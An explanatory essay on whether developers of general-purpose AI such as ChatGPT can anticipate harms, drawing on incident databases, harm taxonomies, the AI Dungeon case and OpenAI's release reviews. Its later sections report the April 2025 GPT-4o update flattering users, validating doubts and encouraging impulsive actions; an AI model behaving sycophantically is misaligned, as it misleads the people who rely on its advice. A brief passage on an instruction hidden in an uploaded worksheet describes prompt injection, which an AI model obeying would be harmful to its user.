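# Can Developers Anticipate the Harms of General-Purpose AI Used by Hundreds of Millions of People?

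## What would it mean to anticipate the harms of a general-purpose AI system?

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of tasks and has no fixed list of uses. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Its rivals include Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google. A user types a request, or prompt, and the system writes an answer. The same system can correct a cover letter, explain photosynthesis, write software or keep someone company.

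The companies that develop general-purpose AI systems employ people to work out in advance what could go wrong. How well they can do this depends on their methods and on what counts as anticipating a harm. For example, a company may list a harm and still have no idea how often it will happen.

The developer of an AI system is the company that trains the model, the program at the core of the system. The deployer is whoever builds the model into a product or service. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the roles are split: the payments company Klarna runs a customer assistant on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI is the developer and Klarna is the deployer.

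### One job or any job

The job of a car's brakes is to slow the car when the driver presses the pedal. An engineer can list the ways they might fail and look for the causes of each: the car does not slow, slows too late, slows when the driver hasn't pressed the pedal, or pulls to one side. The list may have hundreds of entries, and engineers do miss some, but every entry is a departure from one known function.

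A loan-scoring model takes in facts about an applicant (income, debts, past repayments) and estimates the chance that the applicant will not repay. Its developers train it on past loans whose outcomes they know, hold some of those loans back, and check the model's predictions against them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why a single-purpose product like this is comparatively easy to evaluate. The model has one function, so it is clear what to test. It receives only one kind of input, so the test can cover its intended uses. Other people can repeat the test with the same data and get the same result. The risks are also similar across such products. Whether a model scores borrowers, job applicants or tenants, the main concerns are discrimination, decisions made for hidden reasons, and who is responsible for mistakes.

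Developers train a general-purpose model differently, by having it predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text. This method is called self-supervision because the right answers come from the text itself. To predict well, the model has to form some internal representation of the text, which is also useful for many tasks it was not trained on. The European Union's AI Act accordingly defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks".

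This leaves the engineer with no function to work back from. Wang and colleagues describe several possible uses of the same model, and the concerns barely overlap. When it writes children's stories, it may produce unsuitable material or infringe authors' rights. When it drafts legal documents, it may invent facts or reveal clients' confidential information, and when it writes code, it may introduce security holes. If a bank uses the model for lending, all the concerns about the loan-scoring model also apply.

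A hospital that uses a general-purpose model only to draft discharge letters can write a decent list of hazards for that task, and Wang and colleagues would like regulators to take roughly this approach, use by use. The approach helps OpenAI much less, because it offers ChatGPT to almost anyone for almost anything. Raman and colleagues add that even deployers may not fully foresee what people will do with their products.

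A better objection is that there are only so many ways to hurt people, even if the uses of a general-purpose system may be endless. Fraud, self-harm, bad medical advice and stolen passwords all existed before AI, and a few sensible people could list most such harms in an afternoon. This seems right, but someone who puts "bad medical advice" on a list still doesn't know which users will get it, in what conversations, or how often.

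### How many people, how many messages

OpenAI announced on October 21, 2026, in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The number of distinct people is probably somewhat lower. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by OpenAI staff, explains that the company counts login addresses and, for people who have not logged in, browser cookies, so a person with two accounts counts twice. The study used the same method to count 700 million weekly users in July 2025.

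Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached one billion users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). That is a monthly figure, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). A monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses, so it is not directly comparable to a billion weekly users. Claude has far fewer users, an estimated 56 million a month according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (Qazinform, *ChatGPT tops 1 billion monthly users in record time*, June 2026).

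For the study of harm, the number of messages matters at least as much as the number of users, because each message is another chance for something to go wrong. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day on consumer plans alone in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. By July, users were sending about 26 messages each per week. Extrapolating that rate to the users of late 2026 gives about 4.4 billion messages a day.

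At this volume, even a small percentage of messages is a large number. About 10% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified were requests for tutoring or teaching, or over 260 million a day at the June 2025 rate. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, or about 50 million a day. Games and role play, which would rank near the bottom of most testing plans, made up 0.4%, or about ten million a day.

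These shares come from an automatic classifier that labeled a random sample of messages. The sample leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, accounts OpenAI had banned, conversations users had deleted, and everyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions, but they remove children and banned accounts, two groups that anyone looking for harm would particularly want to see.

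The mix of uses also shifts quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT use to 24%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-making features. A set of test prompts that matched real use in the summer of 2024 would have been badly out of proportion a year later.

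Some of the change requires no new features, because people find new uses for existing abilities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. Over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, so English-only tests would not cover the main language of most users.

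### A system that keeps changing

The system being tested also changes. Chatterji and colleagues describe training in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, developers teach it to give good answers, partly by showing it examples of ideal replies and partly by rewarding replies that a grader scores well, and they add constraints against answers they consider harmful. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. After release, the company can train the model further and put the new weights behind the same product name. It can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every user's message. By September 2025, OpenAI had occasionally made both kinds of change, and had also moved ChatGPT through a series of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Deployers can also fine-tune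 a model, which means training it a little more for their own purpose, and Wang and colleagues point out that the original developer may not know that they are doing this or why. A test result therefore applies to one version with one set of instructions, and a company that wants to keep relying on it has to rerun the test after each change.

New features can affect a system's potential harms as much as new weights can. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that act without waiting for a prompt. With the user's permission, a dot can sign in to accounts on websites, and it can pay for purchases if the user confirms each payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A chatbot that only writes text can recommend a fraudulent shop, but an agent with these permissions can also fill in the order, even if both use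 the same model.

### Flaws, incidents and harm types

A harm type is a category of damage, such as fraud or self-harm, not a single event. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report AI system failures, offers suitable definitions of two other basic terms, flaw and incident. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody or something to break an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, so a system can have a flaw that breaks only an unwritten rule. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The term "flaw" covers both what safety engineers often call hazards and what security professionals often call vulnerabilities, which are conditions that may lead to an incident.

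Suppose a company sells a homework helper for pupils aged eleven to sixteen that runs on another company's general-purpose model. A girl working through a biology sheet on the liver mentions that she has a headache and asks how many painkillers she can take. The helper gives her the adult dose. The harm type is injury from wrong medical advice. The flaw is the helper's tendency to answer this way, which existed before she asked. If she takes the tablets and falls ill, that is an incident. If she ignores the answer, it may still be an incident under Longpre and colleagues' definition, provided the company had a rule against telling children what dose to take, because the helper broke that rule in a real conversation.

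### Four achievements

Did the company anticipate this? There are four different things that it might have done.

The developer might have named the type of harm in advance. For example, someone might have listed "wrong medical advice" as a risk before launch, even though the product was meant for homework, not medical advice. This takes about an hour and some imagination, but its usefulness depends heavily on how specific the types are. "Inaccurate answers" would cover the girl's case but be too broad to help anyone. "Adult doses given to children who mention a symptom during schoolwork" would be very useful, but there are thousands of equally specific entries, and no one could list them all.

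Next, the company might have had a test. Its staff write 200 homework conversations in which the pupil drifts into a question about health, a pharmacist writes down what a safe answer contains, and graders mark the helper's replies. Many listed harms have no test, and a test written for another purpose can reveal a harm that was on no list.

Forecasting is harder. The company would have to say beforehand how often the wrong advice will occur among real pupils, which means estimating its prevalence, the share of conversations that contain it. Two numbers go into the estimate:

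prevalence = (share of conversations in which a pupil asks about a dose) × (share of those in which the answer is wrong)

Suppose pupils ask about headaches in 1 conversation out of 5,000, and the helper gets 1 in 50 of those answers wrong. The prevalence of wrong answers is then 1 in 250,000 conversations, so with two million conversations a day, the company should expect eight wrong answers daily. The 200 test conversations help estimate only the error rate, and four failures among 200 is weak evidence even for that. How often pupils ask depends on their behavior, which the company can only guess at before launch from similar products. If pupils hear that the helper is good about headaches and start asking ten times as often, the forecast will be too low by a factor of ten, even though the test was sound.

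Finally, the company might have acted on the warning. It could have delayed the launch, trained the model to refer such questions to a parent or pharmacist, or knowingly accepted eight cases a day, which is also a decision, though perhaps a bad one. It might instead have done nothing because nobody read the test report in the week before release. A company can also act without a forecast. After seeing a single alarming answer, it could block all questions about doses, though the model would then also refuse to help a pupil who only wants to finish a worksheet on the liver.

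After the girl falls ill, the company may say it foresaw the risk, and her parents may say it clearly did not. Both can be right if the company means the entry on its list of risks and the parents mean the other three.

Timing also matters. A warning from the first week's real conversations comes too late for the girl but could still help the pupils after her. Developers who release a system in steps and learn from its use, a policy known as iterative deployment, rely on such warnings to protect later users.

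### Who does the work

Several kinds of team share the job, and their names and responsibilities differ between companies. Safety teams write tests of the model's behaviour and train it to avoid harmful answers. Security teams look for ways an attacker could turn the system against its users or break into the company. Policy teams write the rules on what the model should refuse and what users may do with it. Investigators look into accounts that seem to be misusing the system, for example to commit fraud. Companies also consult outsiders. OpenAI mentions in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it works with a Council on Well-Being and AI and a Global Physicians Network on protections for its users.

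The division between safety and security is visible in developers' public reporting channels. Among the channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for security vulnerabilities. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, and directs complaints about content elsewhere. If the homework helper gave the girl a wrong dose without anyone manipulating it, the safety team would be responsible, but if a stranger had caused the error by hiding an instruction in a worksheet she uploaded, it would be a matter for security, although the harm to her would be the same.

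## Had the harms that occurred been named beforehand?

Naming a type of harm is the easiest of the four achievements. It is also the easiest to check afterwards, because several groups have spent years collecting reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database gathers press reports and groups them by event. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) does much the same. Anyone can check whether each event fits a type of harm that somebody had listed beforehand.

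Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University, did this by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They searched both collections and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. The set extends beyond chatbots, with text systems accounting for 219 incidents, image generators for 93, video for 76, audio for 49, and systems with several kinds of output for the other 62.

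The researchers built their starting list of harms by merging two earlier classifications and adding a third for privacy. Two of them practiced together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and met to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every failure that had contributed. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the case as if the decision had been a mistake.

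The finished taxonomy has 41 harm types in 12 categories, and only one type was absent from the literature reviewed for it. That type, "overburdening ecosystems", is the flooding of a space intended for human work with AI-generated material. Several magazines, for example, received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online portals. Earlier lists may have missed this harm because each submission is harmless on its own, so someone checking a model's answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

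### What went wrong, and for whom

Li and colleagues also sorted the failures behind the incidents by the stage at which they arose.

| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Invented facts (56) |
| Release | 9 | A use the developer failed to anticipate (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

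An incident can appear in more than one row. Failures in how people used the system played a part in 60% of incidents, and malicious use alone in about 40%. In another 80 incidents, people used AI where others expected human work, as when students cheated. In 23, someone relied on a system for professional work without checking the output, as did the lawyers who cited court cases that a chatbot had made up. The preprint describes most incidents as "caused by" use, but Li and colleagues changed this to "associated with" in the published version, which is safer because press reports rarely establish the cause.

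Most incidents hurt people who had not used the system. The most common category, harms to autonomy, consisted largely of impersonation, and in all but one case the victim was someone other than the user. When users themselves were harmed, the usual cause was invented facts. This matters for testing because a test that grades the answers users receive mainly protects users. A convincing fake of an executive's voice could pass such a test because it gives the user what they asked for.

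An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite. Most victims were users, and most of the harm was unintended. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. They may be right, but the earlier researchers used a language model to classify the incidents, which could explain some of the difference.

The six cases of unanticipated use are almost no evidence of how many of the other 493 incidents anyone had anticipated. The label covers only cases where the failure to foresee a plausible use was itself an immediate cause, and a coder working from a newspaper report can't know what a company had anticipated.

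### Is 40 out of 41 a good score?

The literature already contained 40 of the 41 types, but this is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because coders add a new type only when no existing one fits. Coders who start with a type for impersonation, for example, will put a strange new case there if it more or less fits.

A bigger problem is that some of the 499 incidents date back to 2019, while at least two of the starting taxonomies are from 2024. The privacy list came from a review of 321 incidents in AIAAIC, one of the two collections that Li and colleagues then coded. Another taxonomy had been tested on 39 incident reports. So a harm could count as already known because it had happened, been reported in the news, and then been added to a list. That is a sensible way to build a taxonomy, but a match doesn't show that anyone anticipated the harm.

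Checking whether harms were named beforehand also doesn't penalize a list for including harms that didn't occur. Li and colleagues excluded from their 41 types any that matched no incident. When they did their work, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers have identified, had 967 entries from 43 frameworks. A team that adopted the whole repository would seldom meet a harm missing from its list, but it would have very little idea which risks to address first.

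The record of events also has gaps, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition includes the word "sudden", so harm that builds up over months, such as lost skills or growing isolation, rarely appears. Journalists are drawn to deepfakes of famous people, companies have no duty to publish the faults they find in testing, and people who use AI at work against the rules keep quiet about it. A slow, dull harm that was not listed beforehand could be quite common and still be missing from the databases.

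The types of harm are also broad. "Impersonation" covers both fraudsters who pose as a company's executives to steal from it and high-school students who made a racist deepfake of their principal. A developer that listed "impersonation" had named both harms. But a finance department can call the executive back before it pays, while nothing comparable protects a principal once the video has spread among students.

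### How teams draw up their lists

Safety engineers' standard method, failure mode and effects analysis, involves checking a system's functions one by one, so it suits brakes better than general-purpose AI.

Teams can start from a taxonomy instead and ask how each entry might arise in their product. They can also work from scenarios in a workshop, where people with different jobs take one use of the system, list everyone it affects, and imagine how it could go badly for each of them. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale for GPT-4, recruiting more than 50 outside experts to look for risks. It chose the fields partly from risks that earlier models had shown and partly from what users seemed interested in. OpenAI admitted in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks and tests published with the model in March 2023, that this approach probably favored risks already "top of mind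 in academic communities and at AI firms".

Language models can also help developers imagine harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several programs that use them this way. A developer gives AHA! a description of a planned product, and a language model writes examples of harm for each group of people involved. For the homework helper, the examples might include a pupil who takes too many tablets and a teacher who gets the blame. ExploreGen proposes possible uses and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. While the developer is still writing prompts, Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

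These programs produce longer lists of harms. In the user test in *Farsight* (2024), people with the program listed about four more harms on average than people with a written guide. The harms on the longer lists were no more likely or severe on average, so there is no sign that the program steered people toward the harms that matter most.

Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, a program that uses past incidents to warn about harms a new product might cause. A language model describes the product and 2,034 past incidents by the same eight features, such as field, users and kind of output. A second model ranks the incidents by how well they match the product and shows the top five. An AI judge preferred these selections to those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products that appeared in the 20 months after the period the training data covered. However, the judge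 rated only whether the warnings looked relevant, and nobody checked whether the products went on to cause similar incidents. The 21 people who tried the program also noticed omissions, and their comments led to 13 more features, including the vulnerable groups a product might affect.

The obvious test would be to take a dated list of predicted harms, wait two years, and count both the incidents it covered and the entries that never came true. There seems to be no published study of this kind. The date is essential because, after the event, almost any harm looks like something that was on the list. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) says that failures nobody has yet seen are hard to foresee "even when it seems like they should have been predictable in hindsight".

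The closest evidence compares the risks that developers and researchers emphasized with the harms that occurred. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and 52,983 of those still contained the site's unfilled template. From the rest, they extracted 2,863 distinct risks, which they compared with the risks researchers had listed in the MIT repository and with 869 real events from the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which account for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, to which both groups had given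 too little attention.

Many Hugging Face developers are hobbyists, so the results don't show how well OpenAI or Google anticipate harms. Most of the incidents also happened before the cards were written, so the comparison is a poor test of prediction. Malicious use appears in nearly every taxonomy, so the problem there was that people gave it too little weight. Counting the types of harm that were named can't detect this.

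### The right type in the wrong form

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting other companies build products on its models, including GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. Its safety staff worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material under false names. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these misuses, and it had anticipated others but not how common they would be.

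OpenAI had foreseen that GPT-3 could be used for influence operations, but it may have prepared for the wrong kind. Earlier operations had involved people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A trial then suggested that the caps made little difference to how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that make misleading content look popular were the greater danger.

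OpenAI's most public surprise came from a game, AI Dungeon, which the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. A player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted it as an example of its technology's creative potential, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI also required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

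In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that on April 26 Latitude turned on a test filter without telling its players, many of whom were furious. Some complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning.

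Latitude's cofounder acknowledged unwanted sexual content within days of the game's launch, and in the early months players posted on public forums that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. These warnings were addressed to Latitude, the deployer. The model's developer found out about the problem through its own monitoring more than a year later.

A player who had discovered a security flaw downloaded stories from four days that April, searched 188,000 of them for keywords, and found words that suggested sexually explicit content in 31%. This analysis is probably the source of a figure in *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times essay from October 2025 by the person who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021. *Moral hazard* puts the share of "explicitly lewd" conversations at more than 30 percent. A word search is crude, as the laptop example shows, but even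 half that share would have been a lot of erotica for a product that OpenAI was advertising as an adventure game.

Whether OpenAI had named this harm depends on how specific the name has to be. It had a filter for sexual content, so that was certainly on its list. Accounts differ on whether its rules already forbade the stories about children. Utah Business reports that they broke OpenAI's terms of service, but AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the game company's account, says OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid them. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 402*, has the machine-assigned category "Exposure to toxic content", which is broad enough that any list would have contained it.

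After months of debate, OpenAI banned all erotic uses of its models. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be allowed erotic content. The company dropped the plan in March 2026 after investors and staff raised safety concerns, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

### Emotional reliance, from 2021 to 2025

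According to the former safety lead's essay, the reason for the 2021 ban was the team's worry about how intensely users became attached to chatbots and what volatile sexual exchanges could do to people who were already struggling, not the erotica itself. This is a recollection from four years later, but if it is accurate, people at OpenAI had named emotional reliance on a chatbot as a risk, and acted on it in one area, well before ChatGPT existed.

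The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 groups risks under 12 headings, the last of which is "Overreliance". It describes users who trust the model too much and so overlook its mistakes or lose skills they no longer practice. OpenAI also advised companies building on GPT-4 not to imply that it was human and to consider how changes to its "perceived personality" might affect people. This advice comes close to addressing attachment, but the stated concern is that people will believe wrong answers, not that they will grow too fond of the model.

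A footnote in the same card names sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back a user's preferred answer. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to a later model, GPT-4o. It had not tested the update for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, had a section on emotional reliance. GPT-4o could hold spoken conversations, and OpenAI thought its humanlike voice might make attachment more likely. During early testing, staff had noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these instances appeared benign but called for study over longer periods. It added that talking to the model might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human company. The card reported 22 evaluations of the model's medical knowledge and a persuasion study with more than 3,800 participants,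 but its evidence on emotional reliance was one quotation, along with a plan to investigate further.

Fourteen months later, on October 27, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, alongside its longstanding measures for suicide and self-harm. By then it had a working definition, which covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and estimates of how often such signs occur among users.

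In the test, an automated grader checks whether the model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations follow OpenAI's guidelines. The October version of GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version released in August. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies, so the 50% result does not mean that the August model failed half of its ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company created this set of conversations for the October version, so the 50% result was not available before the August release.

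Clinicians estimated a smaller improvement. In 507 responses to difficult conversations, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Both the clinicians and the automated grader judged what the model wrote, but the harm OpenAI had defined is a change in a person's life. A reply that encourages someone to call a friend can pass the test even if that person calls nobody and comes back to the model every night for a year.

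## How do companies look for failures before a release?

A review before a release can find only the problems that someone looks for or happens to notice, as the late arrival of OpenAI's test for emotional reliance shows. A bad result matters only if it can stop or change the launch. OpenAI described its review in some detail in May 2025, after it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

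### The steps of a review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new version went through at the time.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Scores | Not formally |
| Hands-on checks | Conversations between experienced staff and the new version | Impressions | Not formally |
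| Safety evaluations | Requests from would-be wrongdoers; questions on topics such as suicide and health | Results against a safety bar | Yes, mainly on malicious use |
| Frontier risk checks (for the most advanced models) | Tests of whether the model could help with, say, cyberattacks or bioweapons | A capability level | Yes, until safeguards are adequate |
| Red-teaming (for the most advanced models and risky new products) | Attacks by people inside and outside the company | Known and new weaknesses | Yes, in that it carried weight in the decision |
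| A/B test | The new version, given to a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage figures | Not formally |

Offline evaluations use fixed prompts, so staff can give the same ones to the old and new versions of a model and see whether the score has dropped. But these evaluations cover only what somebody thought to write a prompt about.

The hands-on checks, which staff call "vibe checks", are much looser. People who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, talk to the new version and judge whether it responds as it should. They can notice problems that nobody listed in advance. But they can give the people deciding on the launch only an impression, and it's hard to say how much that should count against good scores.

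Most of the safety evaluations that could block a launch tested whether the model would help a user who wanted to do harm. That priority is reasonable, since malicious use played a part in about 40% of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, but these tests do little for a well-meaning user whose chatbot agrees with everything they say. OpenAI also had tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress between models than to block a launch.

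The frontier risk checks follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on severe harm, which it revised ten days before the GPT-4o update reached everyone. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The established categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release. Sycophancy would probably fail the last criterion, because its harms tend to build up over many conversations and the company can withdraw the model. The same revision moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to the Model Spec, limits on political uses, and investigations of misuse.

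People still make the decision, even on these risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

The A/B test came last, after a version had passed the safety checks. It was the only one of these steps in which ordinary users used the new version for their own purposes. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people used the product.

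All this takes time. In April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety official at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That may be true of the steps that produce scores, but automation helps much less with hands-on checks, in which a person is meant to spend hours with the model.

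### How the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI builds an update from many small changes to post-training. Staff test the changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. In simplified form, the total is a weighted sum:

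reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can together make a model more flattering, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. On the main signal, which has a weight of 1, a frank answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. One team adds a signal from user ratings with a weight of 0.5, on which the frank answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The frank answer still has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.95. Another team tests a signal for warmth, also with a weight of 0.5, on which the frank answer scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8. With only this signal added, the frank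 answer leads by 1.10 to 0.90. When the company combines the two changes, the flattering answer leads by 1.35 to 1.30, so training pushes the model toward flattery.

So it was important to test the combined model, and OpenAI did. The offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The review had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's leaders weighed the good results against the testers' vague concerns and decided to launch.

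The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the new version partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used those ratings as one measure in the test. A more flattering model would do well in both, so the test was hardly an independent check on the training. The test also measured immediate reactions. OpenAI admitted in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

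The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage data and user feedback. That night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

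The behavior was common enough to become obvious in a weekend, so users in the A/B test had very probably seen it too, although the group could easily have been too small to reveal a one-in-a-million failure. OpenAI was measuring whether those users liked the answers, not whether the model behaved this way.

### Which achievement failed?

OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a type of harm. Besides the footnote in the GPT-4 system card, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But the company did not take the next step of testing for it, so it had no basis for a forecast.

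It's less clear that OpenAI failed to act on a warning. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model. OpenAI largely agrees, and calls the launch "the wrong call". But the testers did not say what was wrong. A company that stopped every launch because a few testers found the tone slightly off would release very little, and sometimes the testers would just be reacting to something unfamiliar. The lack of a sycophancy test seems to me the larger failure, since a bad score would have shown everyone what the testers were noticing.

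### Was it unpredictable?

"We can't predict every issue," OpenAI concluded. It said it tests extensively before launch for the frontier risks it already knows about, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities and later wrote the essay about its 2021 ban on erotica, objected to this kind of explanation. Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), posted six days after OpenAI's account, argues that the company had not run the right tests. Adler also told Fortune (2025) that the behavior went against OpenAI's own goals for its models. In October 2025, according to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, Adler argued in another essay that OpenAI was doing too little about mental health crises among its users.

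The risk had been known for years. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, programs that learn from human judgments which answers people prefer. These models often scored convincingly written sycophantic answers above accurate ones that contradicted the user. Developers use such scores in training, so Anthropic had described something close to the mechanism that OpenAI blamed two years later. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

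Testing for flattery would also have taken little computing. Staff could have written 1,000 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan or a mistaken belief, and had a second model grade the answers. ChatGPT was handling 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so the test, including the grading, would have needed about a millionth of a day's computing. Writing the prompts and agreeing on how much flattery is too much would have been far more work than running the test.

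This makes a strong case that sycophancy was foreseeable, but a weaker one that harms in general are. Sycophancy is easy to pick out of a list of risks after it has caused trouble. The MIT AI Risk Repository has hundreds of entries, and developers would have to write a test for each one, set a pass mark, and decide what to do when a model fails. A simple test might also have measured the wrong thing. For example, one such test checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, but a model could keep its correct answers in arithmetic and also encourage someone to act on a wild idea. Still, the change in April was so marked that even a rough comparison of the old and new versions would probably have shown it.

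So OpenAI is right that it can't predict every issue, but sycophancy is a poor example of an issue it couldn't predict. The company partly concedes this when it says its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch behavior that its Model Spec discourages.

It may have been harder to foresee how much the flattery would matter. Excessive praise for a poem does little damage, but the same habit is dangerous when somebody asks whether to cut off their family. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A sycophancy score would not have revealed that change, so the company would have needed to look at what people were using ChatGPT for.

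### Behavior as a reason to stop a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would announce even subtle updates. It did not announce its tests of emotional reliance until October.

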